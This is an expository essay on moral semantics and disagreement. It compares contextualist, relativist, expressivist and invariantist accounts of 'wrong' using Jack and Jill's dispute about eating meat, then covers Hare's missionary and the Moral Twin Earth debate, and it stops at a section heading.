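Some contextualists think "wrong" is an indexical, a word like "I" or "yesterday" that picks out different things on different occasions. The philosopher David Kaplan explained such words by distinguishing their character from their content. The content of "I" is the person it refers to on a given occasion. Its character is the rule, known to people who understand the word, that it refers to whoever is speaking. If Jack and Jill both say "I am hungry", their sentences have the same character, but Jack has said that Jack is hungry and Jill has said that Jill is.

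In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, Dreier (2009) sets out a theory on which moral words work in the same way. The character of "wrong" is a function from the speaker's moral standard to a property, roughly the one shared by the acts the speaker disapproves of. Suppose, to simplify, that Jack's standard condemns whatever causes animals avoidable suffering, while Jill's condemns only what harms people. When Jack says that eating meat is wrong, the content of his claim is that eating meat causes animals avoidable suffering. When Jill says it isn't wrong, the content of her claim is that eating meat does not harm people, so both claims may be true.

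Neither of these properties is especially moral. Dreier compares Jack's claim to the sentence "It rained yesterday", which states a fact that the speaker could also have stated by giving the date. Only the way of stating the fact is indexical. Similarly, Jack's claim is moral only in how he makes it and thinks about it, so a contextualist can accept the claim without believing in any special moral facts.

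The main argument for this theory is that it explains why moral judgments motivate people. If Jack said that eating meat was wrong but felt no reluctance to eat it, we would doubt that he meant what he said. Internalists think that being motivated is part of what it is to make a moral judgment, not just a fact about human psychology. This is puzzling if Jack's judgment is just a belief about the world, since a person could apparently believe almost anything about meat and not care. But if the character of "wrong" ties the word to whatever the speaker disapproves of, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong will normally disapprove of it.

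The argument works best if the relevant standard is the one Jack has now. Dreier also allows for a version in which "wrong" refers to what the speaker would disapprove of under ideal conditions, such as knowing more. This makes it easier to see how Jack could be mistaken about his own standard, but it weakens the connection with motivation, because what he would disapprove of if he knew more may not motivate him now. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not favor contextualism over expressivism, which explains the connection at least as easily.

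### Whether Jill has contradicted Jack

The obvious objection is that Jack and Jill now seem to be talking past each other. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, insists that people must be able to disagree sensibly about whether something is good. He uses this requirement against Hobbes, who in effect defined "good" as "desired by me". If one person says "I desire this" and another answers "That isn't so, for I don't", they have not contradicted each other, and only "an elementary confusion in the use of pronouns" would make them think they had. Defining "good" by what the speaker's community desires doesn't help much, because people from different communities still couldn't disagree.

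Lyons made the same complaint about Alice and Barbara, and MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls it the problem of lost disagreement. The problem also affects how we report disputes. Dreier imagines phoning his wife to ask where a tax form is. She says she is sure it's not here, and he concludes that it must be here, where he is. He can't report this by saying "I think the form is here, but she thinks it is not here", since they don't disagree about anything. But Jack can say, "I think eating meat is wrong, but Jill thinks it isn't", so if "wrong" is an indexical, it doesn't behave much like "here".

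A contextualist might reply that even "here" sometimes refers to a place that two speakers share. If Jack and Jill are searching different ends of the same house, "It's here" and "It's not here" can contradict each other. Similarly, "wrong" might refer to a standard that people presuppose they share. Keith DeRose defends this kind of reply for "know", using David Lewis's metaphor of a conversational scoreboard. The scoreboard holds a single standard for everyone in the conversation, and that standard changes as people talk. If Jack and Jill share a scoreboard, Jill is denying exactly what Jack asserted.

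The difficulty is that Jack and Jill don't share a standard, and they may know it. MacFarlane thinks the contextualist has a decent answer to this. Even if neither of them can be saying anything true, each may be talking as if there were a shared standard in the hope of establishing one. His own objection is that people also disagree with people they aren't talking to. At the age of ten, MacFarlane used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now says that they aren't, and it seems to him that he disagrees with his younger self, but there was never a conversation between them and so no scoreboard. Jack can likewise disagree with a butcher who died a century ago. (If the butcher spoke another language, there is the further problem of whether his word for "wrong" means the same as ours.)

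This is a strong objection to the shared scoreboard, but contextualists can also appeal to disagreement in attitude, which Lyons considered and rejected. Stevenson, who calls it disagreement in interest, imagines that A wants to go to the cinema, B wants to go to the symphony, and each wants to change the other's preference. A may point out that Greta Garbo is in the film, and B may reply that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Facts are relevant to their argument, but everything they say may be true.

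According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), relativists such as Wong and Dreier can explain moral disputes as clashes of attitude by taking a person's moral standard to consist of attitudes. Dreier supports this with John Perry's story about a shopper who knows that a man in the supermarket has a leaking bag of sugar but doesn't realize that he is that man. Once he can say "I'm the one with the leaky bag", he stops and deals with it. On the usual view of indexicals such as "I", he has not learned a new content, but thinking of the same fact in a new way has changed what he is ready to do. Similarly, Jack's thought that eating meat is wrong may involve an attitude that the bare thought about animals' suffering does not, and Jill's attitude may clash with his even though the contents of their claims are compatible.

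This explains why Jack and Jill would bother to argue, but it doesn't explain everything they might say. Jill could have answered "That's false", which would be a strange response to "Let's go to the cinema". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that a relativist who explains disagreement by attitudes has little reason to think moral judgments are beliefs. Silk (2019), in *Normative Language in Context*, defends a newer form of contextualism against the objection about disagreement, but acknowledges that contextualism about normative language has had few defenders, even when it was fashionable for other parts of language.

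### One claim and two standards

Assessor relativists try to keep the contradiction between Jack and Jill by letting them argue about a single claim whose truth depends on who is assessing it. This is less exotic than it sounds, because many philosophers already think that the truth of a claim is relative to a possible world. The claim that the Earth has exactly one moon is true in the actual world and false in a possible world where it has two. Assessor relativists add a second parameter. If *w* is the world in which somebody makes a moral claim and *s* is the standard of whoever is assessing it, their rule is:

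- The claim is true, as assessed by that person, if and only if it is true at the pair ⟨*w*, *s*⟩.
- "Eating meat is wrong" is true at ⟨*w*, *s*⟩ if and only if *s* forbids eating meat, given what eating meat involves in *w*.

The world matters because Jack might not object to meat in a world where it grew on trees. In the actual world, Jack's claim is true and Jill's is false by Jack's standard, and the reverse holds by Jill's. No single standard makes both claims true, which is why assessor relativists say that they really contradict each other. Someone who overhears them and wonders who is right must also use a standard, his own.

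MacFarlane developed this approach for words like "funny", "delicious" and "likely", and Dreier notes that MacFarlane does not endorse it for ethics. Max Kölbel is more willing to extend it to morality. In *Faultless Disagreement*, he defines a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Most of his examples concern taste, such as whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, because he thinks it is most natural to say that nobody is at fault in such cases.

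He begins with an argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Applied to Jack and Jill, it goes as follows:

1. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
2. If eating meat is wrong, what Jill believes is not true, so she has made a mistake.
3. If eating meat is not wrong, what Jack believes is not true, so he has made a mistake.
4. Either eating meat is wrong or it is not, so one of them has made a mistake.

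Kölbel avoids the conclusion by revising the first premise. On his version, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true in one's own *perspective*, which is roughly the standard by which a person ought to judge. Jack's belief is true in his perspective and Jill's is true in hers, so neither has made a mistake. Someone in a disagreement can still be mistaken, though. If Jill's standard actually forbids whatever makes animals suffer, and she has never connected this with eating meat, then she is mistaken by her own standard as well as by Jack's.

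This puts Jack in a rather awkward position, though. By his standard, Jill's belief about meat is false. If he calls it false and then adds that she has made no mistake, he sounds as if he is taking it back. Kölbel can reply that by "mistake" he means a failure by the standard Jill ought to use, but Jack may well think that she ought to use a better standard than her own.

Morality also probably does not resemble taste in the way Kölbel needs. The philosopher Huw Price argues that people discuss their disagreements because they assume that one of them must be wrong, and that discussion is valuable because it lets them pool their reasons. Kölbel agrees about many subjects, but thinks it would be crazy to require everyone to agree about whether sardines are tasty. People argue about whether to eat meat, often at length, and seldom treat the question as one of taste. Psychologists would have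 to find out how many of them think that both sides could be right.

### Changing one's mind

Assessor relativism explains retraction better than simple contextualism does. Suppose Jack used to eat meat and say there was nothing wrong with it. If Jill reminds him of this, he will probably say, "I know. I was mistaken." On a contextualist account, he should be able to say that he was right at the time, because "wrong" then picked out a different property. *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* points out that we do treat "tall" as the contextualist account describes. Someone who calls Michael Jordan tall, and later denies it in a conversation about basketball players, won't admit to a mistake.

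Kölbel illustrates the difference by comparing two past beliefs. Suppose that on Monday Jack believed that eating meat was not wrong and also that his own standard permitted it. By Wednesday he has become a vegetarian, and he now thinks the first belief was false and the second was true. A contextualist who gives the two beliefs the same content can't allow this. An assessor relativist can, because on Wednesday Jack judges Monday's moral belief by Wednesday's standard, while his belief about what his standard permitted on Monday remains true.

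Contextualists can explain some retractions by appealing to the standard a speaker would have under ideal conditions. Suppose Jack became a vegetarian because he learned how farms treat pigs. The standard he would have had if fully informed may have forbidden eating meat all along, in which case his earlier claim was false when he made it. But this explanation doesn't work if he already knew the facts and came to care more about pigs.

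### Accepting what someone else rejects

MacFarlane shows that two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a claim and the other rejects the same claim. Suppose the claim that Joe is sitting can be true at one time and false at another. If Jack accepts it at 2 p.m. and Jill rejects it at 3 p.m., they don't disagree, because they are concerned with Joe's position at different times.

In a passage that Dreier quotes, Ragnar Francén uses this kind of example against Kölbel. If Jack's judgment concerns Jack's standard and Jill's concerns Jill's, they may agree completely that eating meat is wrong by his standard and not wrong by hers. The relativist treats the standard as part of what determines whether their claims are true, rather than as part of what they claim, but Jack and Jill still seem to be talking past each other.

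MacFarlane's solution is to ask whether Jack's acceptance and Jill's rejection could both be accurate *as assessed from one point of view*. They can't be if each assessor judges both by his or her own standard, which is supposed to make this a disagreement. If we instead judged Jack's acceptance by his standard and Jill's rejection by hers, both would be accurate, as in the case of Joe.

Brogaard proposes a view without the assessor, which she calls perspectivalism. On this view, "wrong" has the same content for everyone, but what a speaker says is true or false by the speaker's own standard. MacFarlane calls views of this kind nonindexical contextualism, and in a later book he does not count them as relativism. Jill can still say that Jack was mistaken, because she is then the speaker and her own standard applies. Brogaard's theory requires fewer changes to the standard theory of meaning,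 but it implies that Jack and Jill have each said something true without qualification, even though her claim is the negation of his. To call this a disagreement, we would need to know how it differs from the case of Joe.

It also has a surprising consequence for questions. Suppose Jill asks Jack, "Is eating meat wrong?" On one influential account of questions, which Brogaard discusses, the context of Jill's question determines its one true and complete answer. Jill is the speaker, so her standard applies and the true answer is no. If Jack sincerely says yes, his answer is incorrect. Brogaard replies that Jill may be asking an open question, which has more than one good answer, or may just want Jack's opinion. People do sometimes want only an opinion, but someone seriously wondering whether to give up meat isn't usually asking what her own standard already implies, or merely what Jack thinks.

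Dreier doubts that even MacFarlane's solution is enough. We could invent a rule that everyone assesses the claim "Sydney is nearby" from their own location. A man in Canberra who accepts the claim and a woman in Boston who rejects it could not both be accurate, as assessed from any one place, but they obviously don't disagree. Dreier also describes a game in which people with headaches say "It is throbby in here" and people without headaches challenge them. The headache sufferer clutches his head and looks for ibuprofen, which proves that he was right from his own perspective. We could play this game, but the players wouldn't be disagreeing about anything.

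MacFarlane answers that we challenge one another about taste because disputes are uncomfortable, and the discomfort encourages us to bring our attitudes into line. There would be no point in bringing our headaches or our distances from Sydney into line. Dreier thinks this explanation is backwards, since Jack will feel challenged by Jill's attitude only if he already thinks of it as disagreeing with his. If he is right, assessor relativists have not solved the problem of lost disagreement just by giving Jack and Jill the same claim to argue about. They too need to say something about attitudes. Berškytė and Stevens do roughly this in a theory of taste that combines assessor relativism with an expressive component and no longer relies on contradiction to explain disagreement.

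### Reports of what Jill knows

Another problem for assessor relativists comes from verbs like "know" and "realize". Nobody can know something that isn't true, but for an assessor relativist a moral claim is true only by some standard. When Jack says "Jill knows that it is wrong", it is unclear by whose standard eating meat has to be wrong. Jason Stanley raised this difficulty for relativism about "know", and Brogaard extends it to moral words. She rejects all three simple answers to it.

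For Jack to say truly that Jill knows a moral claim, it can't be enough that the claim is true by Jill's standard. Otherwise he could truly say "Jill knows that eating meat isn't wrong" while believing that it is wrong.

Brogaard also thinks it isn't enough for the claim to be true by Jack's standard. Her example is Vinny the Vulture, whose reliable sister tells him that rotten flesh is repulsive. He believes her, although he would find it delicious if he tried it. If only the speaker's standard mattered, his sister could truly say that Vinny *knows* that rotten flesh is repulsive. In the moral version, Jill takes Jack's word that eating meat is wrong, although her own standard permits it. This case is less clear than the vulture's, because Jack might be willing to say that Jill now knows that eating meat is wrong.

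The remaining simple answer is that someone can know the claim only if it is true by every possible assessor's standard. But for almost any action, some possible standard permits it, so hardly anyone would know anything about right and wrong.

Brogaard's solution is to make "Jill knows that it is wrong" true, when Jack says it, only if eating meat is wrong by both his standard and Jill's. Jack should therefore deny both that Jill knows that eating meat is wrong and that she knows that it isn't. The drawback is that a sentence is no longer true or false relative to a single standard, as it was under the original rule. Brogaard thinks that anyone who gives a relativist account of "delicious" or "fun" has to accept this anyway, and her own perspectivalism uses the same solution.

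### Disagreement without a standard

Expressivists avoid the question of whose standard makes Jack's claim true, because they explain the meaning of a moral sentence by the state of mind it expresses, not by what would make it true. In Allan Gibbard's theory, which Dreier discusses, this state is a kind of plan, so when Jack says that eating meat is wrong, he expresses a plan not to eat it.

Jack's plan covers Jill too, because it includes what to do if he were in her situation, with her upbringing and her taste for bacon. A preference for soup is different, because Jack can have it without caring what anyone else orders. If Jill plans to eat meat in that situation, they disagree about what to do there, and we can understand their disagreement without specifying a standard.

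This is an elegant explanation, but Jack and Jill do more with moral sentences than assert them. Jill might say, "If eating meat is wrong, then paying a butcher is wrong", without objecting to either. Gibbard accounts for such sentences by imagining a *hyperplan*, a plan that settles what to do in every possible circumstance. He represents a sentence by a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a hyperplan. "Eating meat is wrong" is represented by the pairs whose hyperplan rules out eating meat. Jill's conditional eliminates the pairs whose hyperplan rules out eating meat but allows paying the butcher. Two sentences are inconsistent if no pair belongs to both of their sets.

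Jill's judgment that eating meat *isn't* wrong is harder to explain as the expression of a plan. She thinks eating meat is permissible, but she may not plan to eat it, perhaps because she doesn't like the taste. She also isn't undecided, as someone who had never thought about the question would be. A set of hyperplans in which some include eating meat and others exclude it can't represent her judgment, because such a set represents indecision. Dreier calls this difficulty the Negation Problem.

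Expressivists could say that thinking an act permissible is just disagreeing with anyone who plans never to do it. But they then have to explain what it is to disagree with a plan. People can disagree even when they can all carry out their plans. Suppose you and I both have headaches and there is one painkiller left. You think people ought to put up with pain, and I think they ought to take the pill. We disagree, but I can take the pill while you go without. If we agreed that each person ought to take the pill, we couldn't both do so.

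Dreier tentatively suggests that moral sentences express something like preferences, which, unlike desires, have to be coherent with each other. Jack prefers that people abstain from meat, while Jill is indifferent, which is different from having no view. Jack couldn't add her indifference to his own attitudes without changing his mind. This seems a promising account of what Jill thinks, but Dreier admits he cannot satisfactorily explain why preferences must be coherent. He also worries that our ordinary idea of disagreement may depend on there being real claims that one person accepts and another rejects. Expressivists would then be relying on an idea they are not entitled to.

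Some critics say that expressivism is still a form of relativism. If Jack's judgment depends on his plans and Jill's on hers, and no fact about meat settles the matter, then eating meat seems to be simply wrong for Jack and not wrong for Jill. Dreier's comparison of the formal theories supports these critics to some extent. A set of pairs of worlds and hyperplans is mathematically equivalent to a function that takes a hyperplan and returns a set of worlds. Contextualists assign moral sentences a function from standards to claims, and a claim can also be represented by a set of worlds. Whether we call the input a plan or a standard makes little mathematical difference, and assessor relativism has the same structure.

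But Dreier concludes that any real difference between these theories must lie in how they use the mathematics. A contextualist puts Jack's standard into the function to find out what Jack has said. An expressivist doesn't need to, because Jack expresses his plan rather than making it part of a claim about eating meat.

The critics also assume that an expressivist must think Jack and Jill are both right. Harman's emotivist did think this, but for a deflationist about truth, Jack can't call Jill right without agreeing with her. Kölbel argues that an expressivist who applies ordinary logic to moral judgments is committed to saying that one of them has made a mistake. We can state his argument without the word "true" by starting from the premise that if eating meat isn't wrong, it is a mistake to judge that it is. Kölbel counts this against expressivism because he wants to allow for faultless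 disagreement, but it helps expressivists answer the charge that they are relativists.

### Belief, knowledge and Jefferson Davis

Invariantists have the simplest account of the conversation. Jack says that eating meat is wrong, Jill says that it isn't, and at most one of them is right. On their view, a moral claim can fit the speaker's own standard and still be wrong, just as an answer in arithmetic can follow from the method used and still be wrong.

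This makes it easy to explain why they disagree but harder to explain how two careful people who know the same facts reach opposite views. Kölbel considers a view he calls mitigated realism, on which one of them has a false belief even though both have reasoned impeccably. He finds it puzzling that a flawless method could mislead us about some facts. Many realists would deny that Jack and Jill's reasoning is flawless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists prejudice, lack of imagination and self-interest among the factors that can distort moral reasoning. Self-interest can make people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do, which might apply to someone who enjoys meat. But this explanation would also need to account for disagreement that persists among people with little to gain or lose.

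Weatherson, in *Attitudes and Relativism*, argues for invariantism from the way we report what people believe and know. He observes that other words whose interpretation depends on context behave in the same way in both kinds of report:

- "We" follows the speaker. If I say that Otto believes that we are fools, or that he knows it, I am talking about a group that includes me.
- "Might" follows the person the report is about. If Otto believes or knows that Smith might be happy, what matters is what Otto's information leaves open, not what mine does.
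- "Tasty" can follow either that person or someone else whom the conversation makes relevant. A report that Suzy knows that a dog food is tasty may mean that it is tasty to dogs, and so may a report that she believes it.

Moral words seem to be different. Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, believed that helping fugitive slaves was wrong. But it is false that he *knew* it was wrong, because it wasn't.

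Contextualists have trouble accepting both that Davis believed that helping fugitive slaves was wrong and that he didn't know it was. If "wrong" refers to the speaker's standard, as "we" refers to the speaker's group, then the report of Davis's belief means that he thought helping fugitive slaves was wrong by our standard, but he didn't think that. If "wrong" refers to Davis's standard, as "might" in a report of his beliefs depends on what he knew, then the report that he knew it was wrong should be true, since he may have known what his own standard forbade. Invariantists can accept both judgments, since Davis's belief was false and nobody can know something false.

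Assessor relativists could reply that Davis accepted the claim that helping fugitive slaves was wrong, but didn't know it, because it is false by our standard. Weatherson thinks this doesn't fit the way words like "might" behave after "know" and "realize". In an example from Kai von Fintel and Thony Gillies, James Bond is safely in London but has planted evidence that he is in Zurich. His colleague Leiter tells him that if Blofeld realizes that Bond might be in Zurich, Bond can relax. The remark makes sense even though both men know Bond isn't in Zurich. It seems that what Blofeld realizes only has to be true relative to Blofeld's information. A relativist who denies that Davis knew therefore has to treat "wrong" differently from "might".

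Brogaard's double standard would give the right results about Davis. Davis believed that helping fugitive slaves was wrong, because it was wrong by his standard, but he didn't know it, because it is not wrong by ours. Weatherson would presumably object that "wrong" still behaves differently in the two reports, unlike other words that depend on context. But he and Brogaard disagree about those other words. Weatherson finds it natural to say that Vinny the Vulture knows that rotting carcasses are tasty, whereas Brogaard thinks this kind of report is false when made by anyone who finds rotten flesh disgusting. If she is right, "wrong" behaves just like "delicious", and Weatherson has not found anything special about it. Weatherson's judgment about Vinny seems more natural, which is some evidence for his argument, but one example is not much to rely on.

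A contextualist might also suggest that wrongness has an objective scale, and that context only sets how bad an act must be to count as wrong, much as it sets how tall someone must be to count as "tall". Weatherson answers with the example of Peter, a philosopher who thinks that doing anything less than the best one can is wrong. In a conversation where nobody expects that much, we can truly say that Peter believes that Bill Gates's level of charitable giving is wrong, but not that he knows it. Here too, Peter's belief does not seem to be about the threshold we have in mind.

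Some people have told Weatherson that his argument begs the question against relativism. He replies that nothing in relativism itself prevents anyone from accepting that Davis believed helping fugitive slaves was wrong, or from denying that he knew it. The trouble comes from trying to do both. This reply is fair, but the argument doesn't count against every rival of invariantism. An expressivist can explain that we refuse to say "Davis knew that it was wrong" because saying it would also express our own opposition to helping fugitive slaves.

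Weatherson does not consider the argument conclusive. If we were convinced that the only alternative to relativism was the error theory, he would rather accept some odd results about "know" than deny that it is wrong to torture babies. But he thinks we can usually give up some plausible assumption about moral judgment instead, such as internalism. This puts him at odds with contextualists like Dreier, whose main reason for tying "wrong" to the speaker's standard was to explain why moral judgments motivate.

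The four theories treat the conversation, and the question "Is eating meat wrong?", as follows:

| Theory | What Jack said | Can Jack and Jill both be right? | Did the question need an index? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism (Dreier) | That eating meat has the property his own standard assigns to "wrong" | Yes, because they are making different claims | Yes, but the speaker's standard supplies it without anyone naming it |
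| Assessor relativism (Kölbel, MacFarlane) | That eating meat is wrong, which is exactly what Jill denies | Each by his or her own standard, but never both by the same one | Not to be a complete question, but an answer is true or false only by an assessor's standard |
| Expressivism (Gibbard) | That eating meat is wrong, which expresses a plan not to eat it and describes no standard | No, since calling them both right would mean agreeing with both | No |
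| Invariantism (Weatherson) | That eating meat is wrong, whatever anyone's standard is | No | No |

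## Translating another community's word for "good"

In his 1952 book *The Language of Morals*, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary arriving on an island of cannibals whose language has a word that they use much as he uses "good", as a general term of praise for people and actions. The missionary praises people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders praise people who are, in Hare's words, "bold and burly and collect more scalps than average". The islanders understand that he is commending the people he calls good, and they find only his choice of people odd.

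Hare thought the islanders' word should still be translated as "good" because they use it to commend, just as the missionary uses "good". If a word's meaning depended on what people apply it to, the missionary's "good" would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". An islander who said that collecting scalps was good and a missionary who said that it wasn't could then both be telling the truth about different things. Hare thought this must be wrong, because they clearly disagree. He concluded that commending is what makes "good" an evaluative word, whatever people commend with it. This supported his own view, close to expressivism, that a moral dispute is more like a clash of commands than a conflict of beliefs.

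Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, retell the story because of its influence but refuse to endorse its "pernicious stereotypes" of native peoples. Hare invented the islanders, but colonizers had long used the same picture of bloodthirsty natives to justify the kind of rule Herskovits complained about. The argument works without the stereotypes because it needs only two communities that commend different things. Later philosophers have usually placed one of the communities on another planet.

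Tersman (2009), in *Attributing Moral Judgments*, treats Hare's question as one about when we can translate a word from an unknown language as "right" or "good". On Hare's view, it doesn't matter whether its speakers apply the word to the same acts as we do, or for the same reasons. Tersman points out that this view threatens moral realism if it lets us translate their word as "good" even when their sentences and ours have different truth conditions. Realists think two people genuinely disagree about morality only if there is some claim whose truth they disagree about.

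### How "water" gets its reference

Whether the missionary and the islanders can be talking about the same property depends on how words come to refer to things. Some philosophers think interpreters should be charitable, which means choosing referents that make most of what people say true. The islanders mostly apply their word to successful scalp-collectors, so a charitable interpreter could hardly take it to refer to the property the missionary has in mind. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a realist can choose a theory of reference that allows speakers to be wrong more often.

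One such theory is the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed for names and for words like "water" and "gold". They deny that "water" refers to whatever fits the description people associate with the word, such as "the clear liquid that fills the oceans". Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is not H₂O but a compound whose long formula he abbreviates to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam thinks visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

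Putnam thinks "water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth already referred to different liquids in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" assumes that it contains the same liquid as most of what people around her have called "water". On Earth that liquid is H₂O, whether or not anyone knows it.

Richard Boyd, a moral realist, extended this theory to "good". *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) describes his account roughly as follows. A word refers to a kind of thing if causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These connections might include ways of recognizing the thing in easy cases, beliefs people pass on to each other, and a habit of deferring to experts. When H₂O is connected to our use of "water"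 in this way, it "causally regulates" that use. On Boyd's account, "good" refers to whatever natural property, or cluster of properties, causally regulates our use of "good".

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be a natural property, because whatever property someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Boyd can answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. He can also explain how the missionary and the islanders disagree. Suppose whatever helps people live well together regulates the use of both words, and the islanders think collecting scalps does this by frightening their enemies. Then both words refer to the same property, the islanders may be wrong about what has it, and nobody needs to ask whose standard of good is meant.

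### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against Boyd with another imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use words that sound like "good", "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, people and institutions. They are normally disposed to do what they call "right" and usually consider doing so more important than anything else. But the properties that regulate these words differ between the planets. On Earth they are consequentialist properties, such as producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth they are deontological properties, which acts have when they satisfy certain duties, even if other acts would have better results. Horgan and Timmons suppose this is because Twin Earthlings feel guilt more intensely and sympathy less intensely than we do.

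Suppose an Earthling says it would be right to break a certain promise because this would make people happier, and a Twin Earthling says it would not be right. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the causal theory is true of moral words, the Earthling's "right" refers to a consequentialist property and the Twin Earthling's "right" refers to a deontological one.
2. If their words refer to different properties, they do not disagree about whether to break the promise.
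3. But they do seem to disagree about it.
4. So moral words do not get their reference in the way the causal theory describes.

The main support for step 3 is the contrast between "right" and "water". An Earthling who tells people on Putnam's planet that water is really H₂O will withdraw her objection once she learns that XYZ regulates their use of the word. But as Freiman explains, a consequentialist who learns which properties regulate the Twin Earthlings' use of "right" will still insist that everyone ought to maximize happiness, and will think the Twin Earthlings have made a mistake about morality.

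Horgan and Timmons think they can use this kind of story against almost anyone who identifies moral properties with natural ones. If a theory allows "right" to refer to either consequentialist or deontological properties, the word's reference is too indeterminate for a realist. If "right" refers to only one of these under the theory, they can describe a planet where it would refer to the other under the same theory. A realist could reply that "right" has the same meaning on both planets but a different referent on each. But then the same judgment could be true for Earthlings and false for Twin Earthlings, so the realist would have accepted the planet as an index.

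Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, thinks the mistake is to treat moral words as words for natural kinds. We defer to scientists about which liquids are the same as the water in a glass, but not about which acts are right. He proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds, which we need a moral theory to identify. Acts that have little in common scientifically might all belong to one moral kind, so Earthlings and Twin Earthlings could mean the same thing by "right" even though different natural properties influence how they use it. This allows for real disagreement, but it also means that we can't find out whether Twin Earthlings are talking about rightness until we know a good deal about what is right. Translators don't usually need that knowledge before they can translate a word.

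### Judging a language that nobody speaks

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014), Janice Dowell doubts that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth tell us anything about what English words mean. She points out that linguists rely on competent speakers' judgments about their own language. But in the Moral Twin Earth case, we have to judge whether an English sentence contradicts a sentence in an invented language that nobody speaks.

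She also thinks the usual description of the case begs the question. Linguists normally count the "bank" that holds money and the "bank" of a river as two words because they have different meanings. So if we stipulate that Twin Earthlings use *our* word "right", we have already assumed that they mean what we mean. To avoid this, we can call their word "R" and say that it functions much as "right" does for us. The question is then whether someone who says "Breaking this promise is right" disagrees with someone who says "Breaking this promise is not R". Our competence in English doesn't equip us to answer, because "R" isn't an English word.

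Horgan and Timmons could answer that most philosophers trust their own judgments about Putnam's Twin Earth, so they should trust these judgments too. Dowell replies that this only links the value of one set of judgments to that of the other. She argues that such judgments would be good evidence only if knowing a word included implicitly knowing what determines its application in every possible environment. She thinks that requirement is far too demanding, given what we know about how people learn languages. The cases also differ in a way that seems to help her, because whether XYZ is water is a question about our word, while whether "R" means "right" is partly a question about the other community's.

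A missionary who had lived on the island for thirty years would be competent in both languages, so his opinion about how to translate the islanders' word would be valuable. But Hare tells us so little about their language that we can only guess what the missionary would say. Judgments about real languages would be better evidence. If Dowell is right, relativists and causal theorists gain support and expressivists lose some, because many expressivists argue for their view on the grounds that it can explain the disagreement on Moral Twin Earth.

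### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

Plunkett and Sundell accept that the two peoples disagree but reject step 2. They think people often disagree while meaning different things by a word, because they are disagreeing about how to use it, which they call *metalinguistic negotiation*. For example, two cooks may know exactly how much chilli is in a soup and still argue about whether it is "spicy". Each uses the word the way he would like the other to use it, though they may not realize that they are arguing about the word.

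The missionary and the islanders might also be negotiating how to use "good". Their argument would not be trivial, because what people call good affects whom they praise and how they live. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that such negotiation is common enough that we can't infer shared meaning from disagreement alone, not that every moral dispute is like this. This would also help contextualists, who could say that Alice and Barbara are negotiating how to use "wrong", even if each is referring to her own society's norms.

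However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this proposal may only move the problem to another word. If Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree about which property they *should* use "right" to refer to, we can ask whether they mean the same by "should". If different properties regulate that word too, they are still talking past each other. The proposal also doesn't fit the missionary's concerns very well. He wants the killing to stop, and he would not think he had won the argument if the islanders stopped using the word but went on collecting scalps.

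In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, the view that a moral word refers to whatever property best fits the word's role in a community's shared moral theory. This theory is roughly the set of principles that best explains how members of the community think and act on moral matters. Two communities with different theories may therefore mean different things by "obligatory". In an example with video game characters, Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, who is from another world, says that it isn't. Elliott and Isserow assume for the sake of argument that both statements are true.

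They use a conversation about the weather to show that Sonya and Kano may still disagree. A match will begin when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both could be right, but Sonya is clearly disagreeing with Kano, because she thinks the wind will keep the clouds away.

The dispute about charity is similar. Sonya thinks obligations give people especially weighty reasons independent of self-interest, so she concludes that people have such reasons to give to charity. Kano thinks the same about what *he* calls obligations, so he concludes that people have no such reasons to give. These conclusions conflict, even though the original statements do not. More generally, if two moral theories connect "obligatory" to the rest of life in similar ways but apply it to different acts, some of their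 implications will probably conflict.

Horgan and Timmons also object that, if analytic naturalism were true, people with different moral theories could not even understand each other. Elliott and Isserow reply that Sonya must know how her own community's theory relates moral properties to each other and to everything else in order to understand it. She can then understand a theory that relates them differently. Otherwise, she could never disagree with her own community's morality.

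Elliott and Isserow's explanation of the disagreement works well if Sonya and Kano mean the same thing by "reason". But someone could describe a planet where that word also has a different meaning. Elliott and Isserow answer that the two peoples' theories would probably still conflict about non-normative matters, such as how people feel and behave. This answer is less convincing, because if Earthlings believe that people usually feel guilty about what Earthlings call wrong, and Twin Earthlings believe the same about what Twin Earthlings call wrong, each belief may be true of the people who hold it. So the explanation is most plausible if some facts about reasons are the same on every planet, which Harman's relativism also seemed to require.

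Explaining the disagreement may not be enough to save Boyd's theory. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* describes cases in which a single person keeps her moral beliefs after recognizing that they don't match, or might not match, the facts that supposedly determine what her moral words refer to. In a similar case, if a woman learned that whatever annoyed her parents had always regulated her use of "wrong", she probably wouldn't conclude that annoying them was wrong.

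### Good as a member of a kind

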